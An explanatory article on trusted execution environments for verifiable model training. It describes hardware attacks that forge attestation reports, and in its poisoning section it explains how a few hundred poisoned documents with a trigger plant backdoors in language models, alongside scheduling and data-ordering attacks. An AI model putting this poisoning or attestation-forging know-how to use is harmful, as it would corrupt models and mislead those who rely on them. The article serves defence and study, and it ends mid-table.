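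Researchers attacked a fully updated Intel machine and extracted a key that the chip uses to certify its attestation keys. The key let them sign SGX and TDX reports for software running with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. It gives the time needed as about 15 minutes.

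The attack also defeated GPU attestation without breaking the GPU itself. An NVIDIA GPU's identity key is fused into the chip, and only one of the chip's internal processors can use it. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. This worked because the program that checks the GPU runs inside the confidential virtual machine, and they had already forged the proof that such a machine existed. They then ran GPU workloads with no TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. A valid GPU report would therefore give the hospital little assurance if it could not trust the processor's report.

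Chuang and colleagues also showed that an attacker does not always need the attestation key. Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX, shares one master key among the computers that validate its transactions. The researchers read one machine's private key directly from its enclave and used it to get the master key for the whole network. If a group of hospitals shared a key in this way, an attacker who compromised any one of their machines could get the key for all of them.

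On AMD hardware, the researchers extracted signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library inside a confidential virtual machine. They report no theft of the root key in AMD's security processor, which supports the argument for keeping the signing key there. However, AMD's notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes research in which someone with physical access might run their own code on that processor. The notice does not mention stolen keys, but such code would at least be much closer to the keys.

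### Attacks that begin by changing memory

WireTap and TEE.fail fit the claim that hardware attackers mostly read data, but other recent attacks do not. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes an attack on the reverse map table, where AMD's SEV-SNP stores the security settings for every page of memory. The hardware checks this table before it lets the hypervisor access a page. A malicious hypervisor can overwrite eight bytes of the table while the system is setting it up, and that single write gives the hypervisor control of the rest of the table.

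The attack breaks integrity first, which then lets the attacker break secrecy. The researchers used their control of the table to read and write the memory of confidential virtual machines, switch on a debugging mode and restore old processor states. They also forged attestation reports. The table protects a page that holds the measurement of the loaded code, so an attacker who can alter that page can make the security processor sign a false measurement with its genuine key. The attack needs no physical access, and it worked on all three generations of AMD processors that support SEV-SNP.

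*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) reached much the same result by a different method. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the machine, both of which SEV-SNP treats as untrusted. The attacker changes how the chip routes data internally, which diverts the security processor's writes and prevents the protective table from being set up properly. The researchers could then read and write a victim's memory and forge reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a possible loss of integrity, and its severity rating lists no effect on confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues report effects on both. In *BREAKFAST* (2026), an attacker makes the same security processor issue requests that give control over the chip's internal connections.

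Some flaws seem to affect only integrity. In AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, a malicious hypervisor changes a setting so that the security processor may copy old data from memory and lose the virtual machine's latest changes. If those changes included a parameter update, training would continue from the older values. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes how a hypervisor could corrupt the value a program uses to track its place in memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found a milder weakness of this kind in the GPU link, where some queue information for the GPU's management processor travels unprotected. A host might therefore reorder, repeat or drop commands, but not change their contents.

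| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Device on DDR4 memory | Encrypted memory traffic from which to infer data | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Device on DDR5 memory and control of the operating system | Secret keys, forged Intel reports, a way past GPU attestation | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| RMPocalypse | Control of the hypervisor | Reading, writing and forged reports | AMD gave it a public vulnerability number and a severity of 5.9 out of 10 |
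| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and startup firmware | Reading, writing and forged reports | AMD issued firmware updates |
| Stack pointer corruption | Control of the hypervisor | A corrupted value inside the virtual machine | AMD released mitigations |

These attacks weaken the claim that integrity is easier because attackers only read. Side-channel attackers do only read, but the hardware also has flaws that let attackers write, and these tend to be worse because they can expose secrets too. Exclaves would also have been vulnerable, because ExclaveFL's proposed design relies on the reverse map table to stop the host from writing and to protect the page through which an exclave requests signatures. On a chip open to RMPocalypse or Fabricked, an attacker could have forged an exclave's records even though the signing key stayed in the security processor.

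The vendors' responses still give integrity a practical advantage. AMD treats flaws that let a hypervisor write to protected memory as faults to repair. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025 and had patches for three generations of processors when the details became public in April 2026. Many ways of reading memory get no such repair. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that a microcode update cannot change the encryption on existing chips.

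This advantage doesn't extend to physical attacks, which vendors mostly exclude from their threat models whether they affect integrity or confidentiality. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* acknowledges a physical attack that could compromise both guarantees and says AMD will not provide a mitigation. Some TEE users now check that a processor is in a known data centre, or accept only specific chips they know are in a safe place. These checks would protect the hospital from a hobbyist who offers a forged TEE from a garage, but not from a cloud company that tampers with its own machines.

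### Which parts of integrity are independent of secrecy

In principle, hardware can block writes without relying on a secret. It checks whether a program may change a page of memory, and the result does not depend on whether an attacker can read the page. Hashes can also link an input, a program and an output without secrecy, because anyone can compute a hash and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same one. If a side channel exposed every X-ray, parameter and gradient in the hospital's run, all 100,000 training steps could still be correct.

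Proving this to someone elsewhere does require a secret key, because the proof is a signature. But the key is short and the training program never uses it, whereas keeping the X-rays confidential means hiding all of them, and everything computed from them, while the program uses them at every step. A chip designer can put the key in a separate processor, but cannot move the whole training run there. This is the best reason to think that execution integrity is the easier guarantee for hardware. It still holds after the recent attacks, although they show that the write protection around the key has to work as well.

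The integrity of most current systems still depends partly on keeping keys in TEE memory secret, so a leak can also compromise integrity. TEE.fail showed that Intel's attestation keys are in that memory, and connections to other machines and to GPUs depend on session keys there too. Signing each result in hardware, as ExclaveFL proposes, would remove some of this dependence, but the GPU link would need a different design.

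The consequences of a leak also depend on when it happens. Someone who steals an X-ray a year after training still violates the patient's privacy, but stealing the signing key that late does not change the model, and an auditor who checked the records at the time of training can still rely on the result. A new auditor could not tell genuine old records from forged ones unless a trusted party had stored copies before the theft.

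## How much of a training run fits inside a trusted execution environment

A TEE can attest only to computations that run inside it, so the dispute over integrity depends partly on how much of a training run fits there. Premise 4 of the argument that integrity is harder to guarantee than confidentiality was that some stage always stays outside. Mo and colleagues attribute this to the limited resources of TEEs. Many of the systems they surveyed ran on hardware with very little protected memory, and that hardware has since changed a great deal.

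### The memory that training needs

According to the survey, the common early version of Intel's SGX had 128 MB of protected memory. TrustZone, Arm's TEE for phones and other small devices, typically had 16 to 64 MiB (a MiB is about 5% larger than a MB). A program that needs more can keep some of its data in ordinary memory and swap pieces in and out, which is called paging. The processor has to encrypt each piece as it leaves protected memory, then decrypt and check it when it returns. Mo and colleagues report that paging can make machine learning 100 to 1,000 times slower, which would stretch a one-hour job to between four days and six weeks.

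Training needs much more memory than this. Take a language model with 7 billion parameters. In a common setup, the training program stores the following for each parameter:

- the parameter in a compact format for the main calculations (2 bytes);
- its gradient (2 bytes);
- a more precise copy of the parameter for the optimizer to update (4 bytes);
- two running averages kept by Adam, a widely used optimizer (8 bytes).

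That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for the whole model, which is 875 times the memory of early SGX. This total excludes activations, the layer outputs that the program has to keep from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Every example in a batch produces its own activations, so larger batches need more memory.

The hospital's pneumonia model would be much smaller, but it probably would not have fitted either. At 16 bytes each, 8 million parameters fill 128 MB and leave no room for activations, X-rays or the program. An image model with 25 million parameters needs 400 MB.

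Researchers worked around the memory limit by using small models and small batches, or by running only inference in the TEE. Inference needs no gradients or optimizer state, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB instead of the 112 GB needed for training.

### How SGX grew from 128 MB to 512 GB

Early SGX had little protected memory because the hardware checked all of it so thoroughly. For every block of encrypted memory, the processor stored a check value, computed with a secret key, to detect alterations, and a version number that went up with each write, to detect replays of older blocks. But an attacker could put back the old version number too, so the processor had to protect the version numbers with further numbers, and those with others, up to a root that never left the chip.

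This tree of checks takes more time and space as memory grows. Suppose a block holds 64 bytes and each number in the tree covers eight below it. Then 128 MB of memory has about 2 million blocks and needs a tree with seven levels, while 512 GB has 8.6 billion blocks and needs eleven levels. At 512 GB, each read may need up to eleven checks, unless the chip already has some of the numbers in its cache, and each write changes numbers at every level. If a number takes 8 bytes, the lowest level alone occupies 64 GB. *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a new memory design for servers, reports that beyond 256 MB the hardware overheads outweighed the benefits.

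Encryption alone doesn't have this problem. Intel adopted AES-XTS, which encrypts each block separately, using a key and the block's address. The encrypted block is the same size as the original, and reading it takes the same work however many other blocks there are. Intel describes the switch to AES-XTS as the main change that let SGX grow. Its third-generation Xeon server processors support up to 512 GB of enclave memory each, or 1 TB in a machine with two. Some later models support only 64 or 128 GB. The 7-billion-parameter model fits on a 512 GB processor with 400 GB to spare.

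Intel removed the integrity tree to make the larger memory possible. In a notice about two attacks that used devices on the memory bus, Intel states that AES-XTS encryption gives limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical access. The processor still stops other software from writing to an enclave's memory, so an attacker needs hardware between the processor and its memory chips to replay old data.

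The one-parameter model from earlier shows what such an attacker could do. The first training step moves θ from 1 to 2.6. If the attacker then puts back the old encrypted block, θ is 1 again, and the next step moves it back to 2.6. If the attacker did this after every step but the last, the run would complete all 100,000 steps and finish at 2.6. The attacker doesn't need the encryption key. In a real run, the attacker would also have to know which blocks hold the parameters and wait until the values had left the processor's cache. If the attacker overwrites the block with random data instead, θ decrypts to a scrambled value, and the encryption alone doesn't let the program detect the change.

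Some designs fall between plain encryption and a full tree. Intel (2026) describes three memory encryption schemes for its server processors, one of which stores a 28-bit check value for each block. A random change would go undetected about once in 268 million attempts. The check value catches altered data without a tree, but an old block restored along with its old check value would presumably still pass. Asad and Grunseid say that TDX detects replay, which is plausible for attacks by software but looks doubtful for attacks by a device on the memory bus.

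*SecScale* proposes a way to restore replay protection for large memories. The design replaces the single tree with many smaller structures and lets the processor use data before verification finishes. According to the paper, no other proposal from the previous three years combined large memory, modest slowdown and replay protection on general hardware.

The history of memory protection supports the view that integrity is harder to provide than confidentiality. When Intel needed more capacity, it kept the encryption but stopped protecting integrity against physical attackers. Confidentiality also became weaker, because the new scheme's repeating ciphertexts made the TEE.fail attack possible, but Intel did not abandon it altogether.

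### Leaving part of the model outside

Partitioned execution avoids the memory limit by running only part of the model inside the TEE. Designs usually divide the model by layers. Mo and colleagues also describe designs that divide a single layer into sections and process one section at a time, which saves memory but allows less parallel computation.

A TEE can run inference on a whole model with little memory by loading one layer, computing its output and then replacing that layer with the next. This is harder in training because the backward pass needs the layers again in reverse order, along with their activations, so more data crosses the TEE's boundary. Mo and colleagues cite evaluations in which partitioned training added roughly 10% to 20% more overhead than partitioned inference.

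If the owner cares about confidentiality, they can choose which layers to run inside the enclave based on what must stay secret, as with the early layers that protect the hospital's original X-rays. The owner can also mask the data that goes outside. Suppose an enclave uses an untrusted GPU to multiply a private value, 5, by a weight of 3. The enclave picks a random mask, 40, and computes 3 × 40 = 120 in advance. It sends 45 to the GPU, which returns 135, and the enclave subtracts 120 to get 15. (Real designs use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed maximum, so the masked value is equally likely to be any number in the range.) This version hides the 5 from the GPU but not the weight.

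Suppose the administrator changes the GPU's result from 135 to 138. The enclave subtracts 120 and gets 18 instead of 15. The private value is still hidden, but only a separate check of the product would reveal the error.

Training also weakens the advantage of masking. The enclave can prepare 3 × 40 in advance only while the weight stays at 3, but training changes the weights at every step. Computing a new correction inside the enclave each time would take about as much work as the multiplication that masking is meant to move outside it. According to the survey, a masking design called Slalom runs 4 to 20 times as fast as SGX alone but supports only inference. Another, Goten, supports training and runs 6.84 times as fast as SGX, but it relies on several servers that do not collude.

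Leaving layers outside the TEE also endangers the layers inside. Suppose the hospital's model has ten layers and the TEE runs the first two and the last two. If the administrator changes one output of layer 5, layers 9 and 10 compute a prediction from altered data, which gives the wrong loss and the wrong gradient. The gradient then passes back through the outside layers, where the administrator can change it too, before reaching layers 1 and 2. The optimizer inside the TEE updates the protected layers using the gradients it receives, so the administrator can influence their parameters without seeing them.

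Some layers may matter more than others for integrity as well. AegisDNN, a 2021 design in the survey, profiles layers for safety and is meant to protect only integrity. But it is designed for inference, where an error affects one prediction, while an error in any layer during training can carry over into every later step.

### Bringing the GPU inside

GPU TEEs can make partitioning unnecessary. Protected memory on the main processor does not help much if training has to run on GPUs, but NVIDIA's confidential mode brings those GPUs inside the TEE without requiring changes to the application. This mode is the strongest evidence that the capacity limit no longer applies.

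*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains how this works on Hopper's H100. A GPU has to hold data unencrypted in its own memory while it computes, so the H100 reserves most of its memory as a protected region that the host cannot access. The X-rays arrive encrypted through the shared staging buffer, and the GPU decrypts them inside the protected region. The GPU's memory chips sit in the same package as its processor, so an attacker cannot simply clip a device onto the wires between them, as researchers did with server memory. Opening the package risks destroying the GPU, and the threat model excludes that attack.

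Each H100 in that study had 80 GB of memory, so the 7-billion-parameter model needs at least two. At first, NVIDIA's software let a confidential virtual machine use only one GPU. A later mode, the fastest multi-GPU setup on Hopper, allowed several but left the NVLink connections between them unencrypted for speed. GPUs that train a model together exchange gradients or activations over these links, and someone who tapped them might be able to read or change the data, compromising confidentiality or integrity.

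Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the whole 112 GB fits on one GPU with 71 GB left for activations. Larger models can use several B200s connected by encrypted links. Eight of them have 1,464 GB, which at 16 bytes per parameter would hold a model of about 91 billion parameters, not counting activations.

| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 80 GB | 183 GB usable |
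| Protection of that memory | Access controls; data unencrypted | Encrypted, according to Asad and Grunseid |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Transfers to and from the main processor | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted, through a staging buffer |
| GPUs needed for the 112 GB | At least two | One |

Protecting integrity takes much less work on the links between the processor and the GPU than in main memory. Transfers on these links use AES-GCM, which encrypts each message and adds a check value. Because messages arrive in order, the two sides can detect a replay by counting them. In memory, a program may rewrite any block at any time, so every block needs its own version number. The integrity tree's high overhead comes from protecting memory against physical replay, and does not show that integrity always requires more overhead than confidentiality.

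### The cost of inference

The H100 and B200 GPUs do their calculations at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delays come from moving data and sending commands, so their length depends heavily on the software.

Asad and Grunseid measured how much protection slows a machine with eight B200 GPUs by running the same hardware with protection on and off. Sending one command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. A model may need many commands to produce each token (a word or part of a word). In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded the commands once and submitted them as a single bundle, the step took only 1.04 times as long with protection.

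Waiting for results can reduce throughput just as much. Popular serving software normally copies one token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next. Confidential mode forced the GPU to wait for the copy, and throughput on one model fell by more than a third. On another model, a patch that moved the copying to a separate worker removed almost all of the loss.

| Hardware running inference | Loss of throughput | Measured by |
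|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor, SGX or TDX | About 5–11% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| Two Intel processors, TDX | About 12–24% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| One H100 | 4–8% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| One B200, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, patched software | Under 1% in most tests | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, patched software | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
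| Eight B200s, patched software | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

The results for several GPUs depend on fairly long answers. With eight B200s, the performance loss rose to about 14% when the model produced only 256 tokens, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and a short answer spreads that overhead over less generation time.

### The cost of training

Training on several GPUs requires much more communication. In data-parallel training, each GPU has a copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients before updating the parameters. In a common method, the ring all-reduce, each GPU passes a piece of its gradient to its neighbour, which adds its own piece and passes on the sum. Further passes distribute the totals. The whole process takes six rounds with four GPUs and fourteen with eight.

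*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that GPU TEEs greatly slow training distributed across several GPUs, because both the sender and the receiver have to do cryptographic work in every round of communication. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average as without protection. For the language model GPT-2-XL, it took 41.6 times as long, which would turn a 30-day run into more than three years.

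Much of this slowdown came from sending many small messages. Training software normally sends gradients in small groups as soon as they are ready, so that communication overlaps with computation. With encryption, the fixed overhead of each message cancelled most of the benefit of this overlap. Sending larger groups required fewer messages and reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times, at which a 30-day run would still take three months.

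Asad and Grunseid got far better results on eight B200s. For a model with 41 billion parameters, a training step took 13.95 seconds without protection and 15.8 seconds with it, an increase of 13%. At that rate, the 30-day run would take about 34 days. For a model of similar size that uses only some of its parts for each input, the increase was 11%. They attribute all of the added time to encrypted communication between the GPUs.

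The encrypted links on Blackwell probably explain much of the difference. In the same tests, encryption reduced the links' bandwidth by 10% to 18%, but small messages took about four times as long to arrive. But the two studies also used different models and divided the work differently. Asad and Grunseid split each model across the GPUs, whereas in the earlier study every GPU had a full copy. Their results do not show how much GPT-2-XL would slow down on Blackwell.

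Their headline range of 10% to 13% also leaves out their worst result. When they trained the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers, protection made each step 24% longer. They attribute this to 8-bit arithmetic shortening the step, so that communication takes up a larger share of it. But their unprotected 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 16-bit one, so that can't fully explain the increase. All the figures come from one machine, tested by researchers at Confidential.ai, and might differ elsewhere.

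Neither study reports how much confidential computing slows training on a single GPU. The slowdown should be small if the program bundles its commands, since there are no links between GPUs to encrypt and the calculations run at nearly full speed. In the ExclaveFL tests on H100s, confidential virtual machines accounted for a slowdown of about 4%. Loading data would not be a serious obstacle for the hospital. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers from the main processor at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 unencrypted. If each of the 100,000 X-rays takes 1 MB, even the slower rate would move all of them in about half a minute.

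### Runs that need more than one machine

The largest models need more GPUs than one machine holds, and there is little evidence on confidential training across machines. GPUs in separate machines can normally exchange data directly through the network cards. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so data sent over the network between GPUs has to pass through the main processors of both machines. Asad and Grunseid describe this route but did not measure it.

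A newer standard would let the TEE accept a GPU or network card as a trusted device with direct access to the TEE's memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that Linux gained initial support for parts of this standard in February 2026. At that point, NVIDIA's driver notes still listed only staging buffers for Hopper and Blackwell.

NVIDIA's other approach is to make the protected machine bigger. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, encrypts every connection among them. If each GPU had only as much memory as a B200, the rack would have about 13 TB, enough for more than 800 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026) reports that availability would start in the second half of 2026, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production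 for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle's cloud among the first adopters. These reports describe what NVIDIA designed the rack to do but don't show how fast it trains with the protection on. A run that spans several racks also still has to send data between them.

### The stages that remain outside

Memory limits are no longer a good reason for the hospital to run any of the computation outside TEEs. It could clean the X-rays, split them into training and test sets, train the model, test it and sign the result, all inside TEEs.

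Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, built a system for training models on data from several owners. Separate confidential virtual machines process each owner's data, combine the updates, coordinate the run and distribute the keys. The extra isolation and integrity checks slowed training by less than 24% compared with an unprotected system, and by less for larger models.

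The extra capacity brings more code inside the boundary, including a full operating system, and a bug in any of it could compromise confidentiality or integrity. The launch measurements don't cover the operating system's kernel and files, so Chen and colleagues had to add their own checks for them.

Even their system leaves several stages outside the TEE. The datasets and finished models are encrypted but kept on untrusted cloud storage, and the messages between machines cross an untrusted network. Chen and colleagues also assume that the owners supply the data they agreed to supply. In the hospital's case, the X-rays are taken and labelled outside the TEE, and the model is used in clinics whose computers may have no TEE. A larger TEE would not make the doctors' labels correct, so premise 4 still holds, but a shortage of memory is no longer the main reason.

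Small devices are the exception. If clinics wanted to retrain the model on handheld devices with TrustZone, they might still have only 16 to 64 MiB of protected memory and would have to run most of the training outside it.

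## Training data, scheduling and outputs that the hardware does not control

Even if the hospital had a flawless TEE that could hold the whole training program and block all outside writes, doctors would still supply the labels, the cloud company would still decide when the processor runs and when data arrive, and the finished model would still have to leave the TEE. An attacker can use each of these to change the result without tampering with the protected computation.

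### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means altering the training data so that the model gives wrong outputs. The 300 changed labels were a crude case, and a careful test might expose them. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. For example, a small mark in the corner of an X-ray might make the model report healthy lungs. The model would still pass the hospital's tests, because the test X-rays don't have the mark.

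In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as such a percentage, which suggested that large models were fairly safe, since 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text to plant.

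The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

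The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the training data would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of that length.

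Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Training on clean data afterwards does seem to help. In a separate test on a model from the open Pythia family, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text. The rate depended on how the researchers had spread the poison through the earlier batches.

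Gibberish is simple to teach, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier work in which pretraining poison survived that stage at poisoning rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studied models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that write shell commands, and reports that backdoors planted at a rate of 0.1% survived three successive kinds of clean post-training. But the attacker was allowed 32 attempts in that measure, and a second way of writing the poison produced a much weaker backdoor.

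A rate of 0.1% is about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, so it is still unclear whether so few documents would survive a realistic pipeline. But an attacker may be able to achieve the higher rate. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

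None of these figures applies directly to the hospital, which trains an image classifier. For classifiers, *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which changing the labels of around 50 training samples was enough to cause failures.

As with the 300 labels, the TEE correctly computes the parameters that result from the poisoned files. If several hospitals pool their data, the TEE could make poisoning harder to spot, because it prevents them from inspecting each other's X-rays.

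### Thread scheduling

A training program usually runs as several threads, which are sequences of instructions that the processor can run side by side. SGX protects what the threads compute, but the operating system still controls when each one runs. A hostile schedule only slows most programs down, but Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020) found in *Game of Threads* that it can change the model in one kind of training.

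In asynchronous training, threads share one set of parameters and don't wait for each other. Each thread reads the parameters, computes a gradient and applies its update, even if other threads have since changed the parameters. This is fast, and it normally works because the threads run at similar speeds.

An attacker who controls the operating system can make some threads run much more slowly than others. In the one-parameter model from earlier, suppose a thread reads θ = 1, computes an update of +1.6, and the operating system then pauses it. The other threads bring θ to the right answer, 3. When the paused thread resumes, it adds its 1.6 and θ becomes 4.6. If training ends there, the hospital gets a model with θ = 4.6, although every thread ran the correct code on the correct data. The attacker has to resume the thread near the end of training, because the model would recover if training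 went on.

The simplest attack in the paper exploits the learning rate, which many programs reduce during training. The attacker pauses a thread while the rate is 0.1 and releases it when the other threads have reached 0.001, so the paused thread's update is about 100 times too large. A few such updates could wreck an image classifier that had been more than 90% accurate.

A second attack uses a side channel to damage the model's integrity, pushing it towards a class the attacker chooses. Because batches are random, a thread sometimes draws one with unusually many images of a single class. The attacker watches which parts of memory the enclave reads, waits for such a batch and pauses that thread. The attacker must know which images belong to the class, for instance because the labels are public. The test dataset, CIFAR-10, has ten equally common classes, and a normal model picks each one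 about 10% of the time. After two updates from batches of 64 images, 30% of them from the target class, the model picked that class 26% to 37% of the time.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues had to test the attack in two parts because nobody had published a complete asynchronous training system for SGX. Using a small prototype on an SGX processor, they confirmed that the operating system could recognise a suitable batch and hold back the thread. They measured accuracy in ordinary code written with PyTorch, a standard training library, where they applied the harmful updates directly.

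Making threads wait for one another at the end of each pass through the data stops the attacks on the learning rate, and so does keeping the rate on a central server. Neither stops a third variant, which uses many threads with outdated parameters. Methods that filter out bad workers assume that only some workers are bad, but the operating system can manipulate all of them.

Synchronous training, such as data-parallel training with an all-reduce, removes the problem. No update happens until every gradient has arrived, so pausing a thread delays the step without changing its result.

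A confidential virtual machine probably makes the attack on asynchronous training harder without ruling it out. Its own operating system chooses which thread runs, so the host can't select one directly, but the hypervisor can still pause a virtual processor along with whatever thread is running on it. Programming errors can also make timing attacks possible again. Mo and colleagues cite SGXRacer, a study that found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in enclave code where an attacker could exploit the scheduling of threads that share data. They also cite a flaw that let a malicious hypervisor inject interrupts into AMD's confidential virtual machines.

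### The order of the data

Training also depends on the order in which the program sees its data. Let *g*ⱼ be the gradient of batch *j* at the starting parameters θ₁, and let *H*ⱼ describe how that gradient changes as the parameters move. After *N* steps with a small learning rate η, the parameters are approximately

θ₁ − η Σⱼ *g*ⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ *H*ⱼ *g*ₖ.

The first sum is the same whatever order the batches come in, but the second depends on which batches *k* came before batch *j*, and an attacker can exploit that dependence.

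Adding a second training example shows the effect of order. Example A is the earlier *x* = 2, *y* = 6, and example B is *x* = 1, *y* = 1. Starting from θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, training on A then B gives θ = 2.28, while training on B then A gives θ = 2.6. The difference, 2.28 − 2.6 = −0.32, is the order-dependent term, 0.1² × 2 × (−16).

Shumailov and colleagues built attacks that exploit this effect without altering any records. Their attacker controls something between the storage and the training program, such as the disk or the operating system's file handling, and doesn't need to see the model. During the first pass through the data, the attacker trains a smaller model on the same batches. In later passes, the attacker ranks the records by how badly the smaller model predicts them and delivers them in a harmful order, such as easiest first.

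On CIFAR-10, the undisturbed model reached 90.5% accuracy. Changing only the order of whole batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%, but accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points when each pass used newly drawn batches. Moving individual images between batches did far more damage, and in most later passes the model was about as accurate as random guessing. A single badly ordered pass could still affect the model more than 90 passes later.

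A backdoor would worry the hospital more than a model that guesses at random, which it would notice. Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor using only clean images. They searched the dataset for ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch and trained the model on those instead. With a conspicuous flag-like pattern as the trigger, an attacker who could see the model's loss got the intended wrong answer in 69% to 91% of cases, depending on the batch size. Without that access, the rate was 49% to 68%. With directly poisoned images, it was more than 99%. With nine white lines as the trigger, the rate for an attacker without access to the model was less than 18%, compared with about 10% for an untouched model. The method therefore works on small image models, but much less reliably than poisoning.

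These attacks work only if the training program accepts whatever the storage delivers. The hospital's program can instead choose a random order inside the TEE, request each X-ray by number and compare it with a hash stored for that number. A signature on each file would not be enough, because X-ray 512 would still have a valid signature if the host sent it in place of X-ray 17. It would not match the hash stored for 17.

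The random order of the training data has to come from a seed that the host can't influence or guess. The PyTorch code in *Game of Threads* used a constant seed, so an attacker could have predicted every batch. *Game of Threads* suggests drawing the seed from the processor's own random number instruction instead. For fine-tuning, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sampler whose choices an auditor can replay. If the party running the training is also under suspicion, it should not be free to choose the seed, since it could try many seeds and keep the order that suits it.

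### Models and results after they leave

A signature made inside the TEE lets clinics detect a replaced model file, but they may never receive the file. Mo and colleagues point out that if the cloud company also runs the model for the clinics, someone on the server can fake a prediction after it leaves the TEE.

Signing only the word "healthy" would not help much, because the administrator could save a signed "healthy" from one patient and send it for another. The signature needs to cover the prediction, hashes of the X-ray and the model, and a fresh value from the clinic, like the challenge in attestation. Clinics that download the model also have to check its version, because an outdated release still has a valid signature.

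*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes binding signed claims about a model's training to the hash of the model file, so that nobody can attach them to a different file. Before the model enters a trusted system, an automatic gate checks the claims and admits, blocks or quarantines the model. In the paper's example, the gate quarantines a downloaded model that has no signer and is in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. The paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results yet.

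Outputs are the easiest of the three to protect. The TEE has the exact result it produced, so it only has to sign that result in a form that ties it to one request.

### Provenance records

The same techniques can protect incoming data if they start at the sensor. Mo and colleagues describe designs in which the sensor's own TEE hashes and authenticates what the sensor records. An X-ray machine with this feature would let the hospital detect any later change to an image. But an attacker can change what is in front of the sensor. If someone tapes a metal marker to a patient's gown as a trigger, the machine will sign the image as authentic with the trigger in it.

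No sensor produces the labels, and a radiologist's signature on a diagnosis would not rule out a mistake or a bribe.

The timing of the hospital's hashes also matters. A hash of the dataset computed just before the upload can't reveal that someone changed 300 labels a week earlier. If the hospital hashes each label as the radiologist enters it and stores the hashes where the intruder can't reach them, it can detect the change. Even early hashing may not help with text from the web, because the attacker can write the original page. All 250 poisoned documents in the language-model study could have had valid hashes from the day they appeared.

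Several systems combine the hashes into a signed record of a whole training run. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, present one of their own and compare it with three others:

| System | Basis for trusting the record | What the record covers |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Intel TDX | Training and inference steps, in a permanent log |
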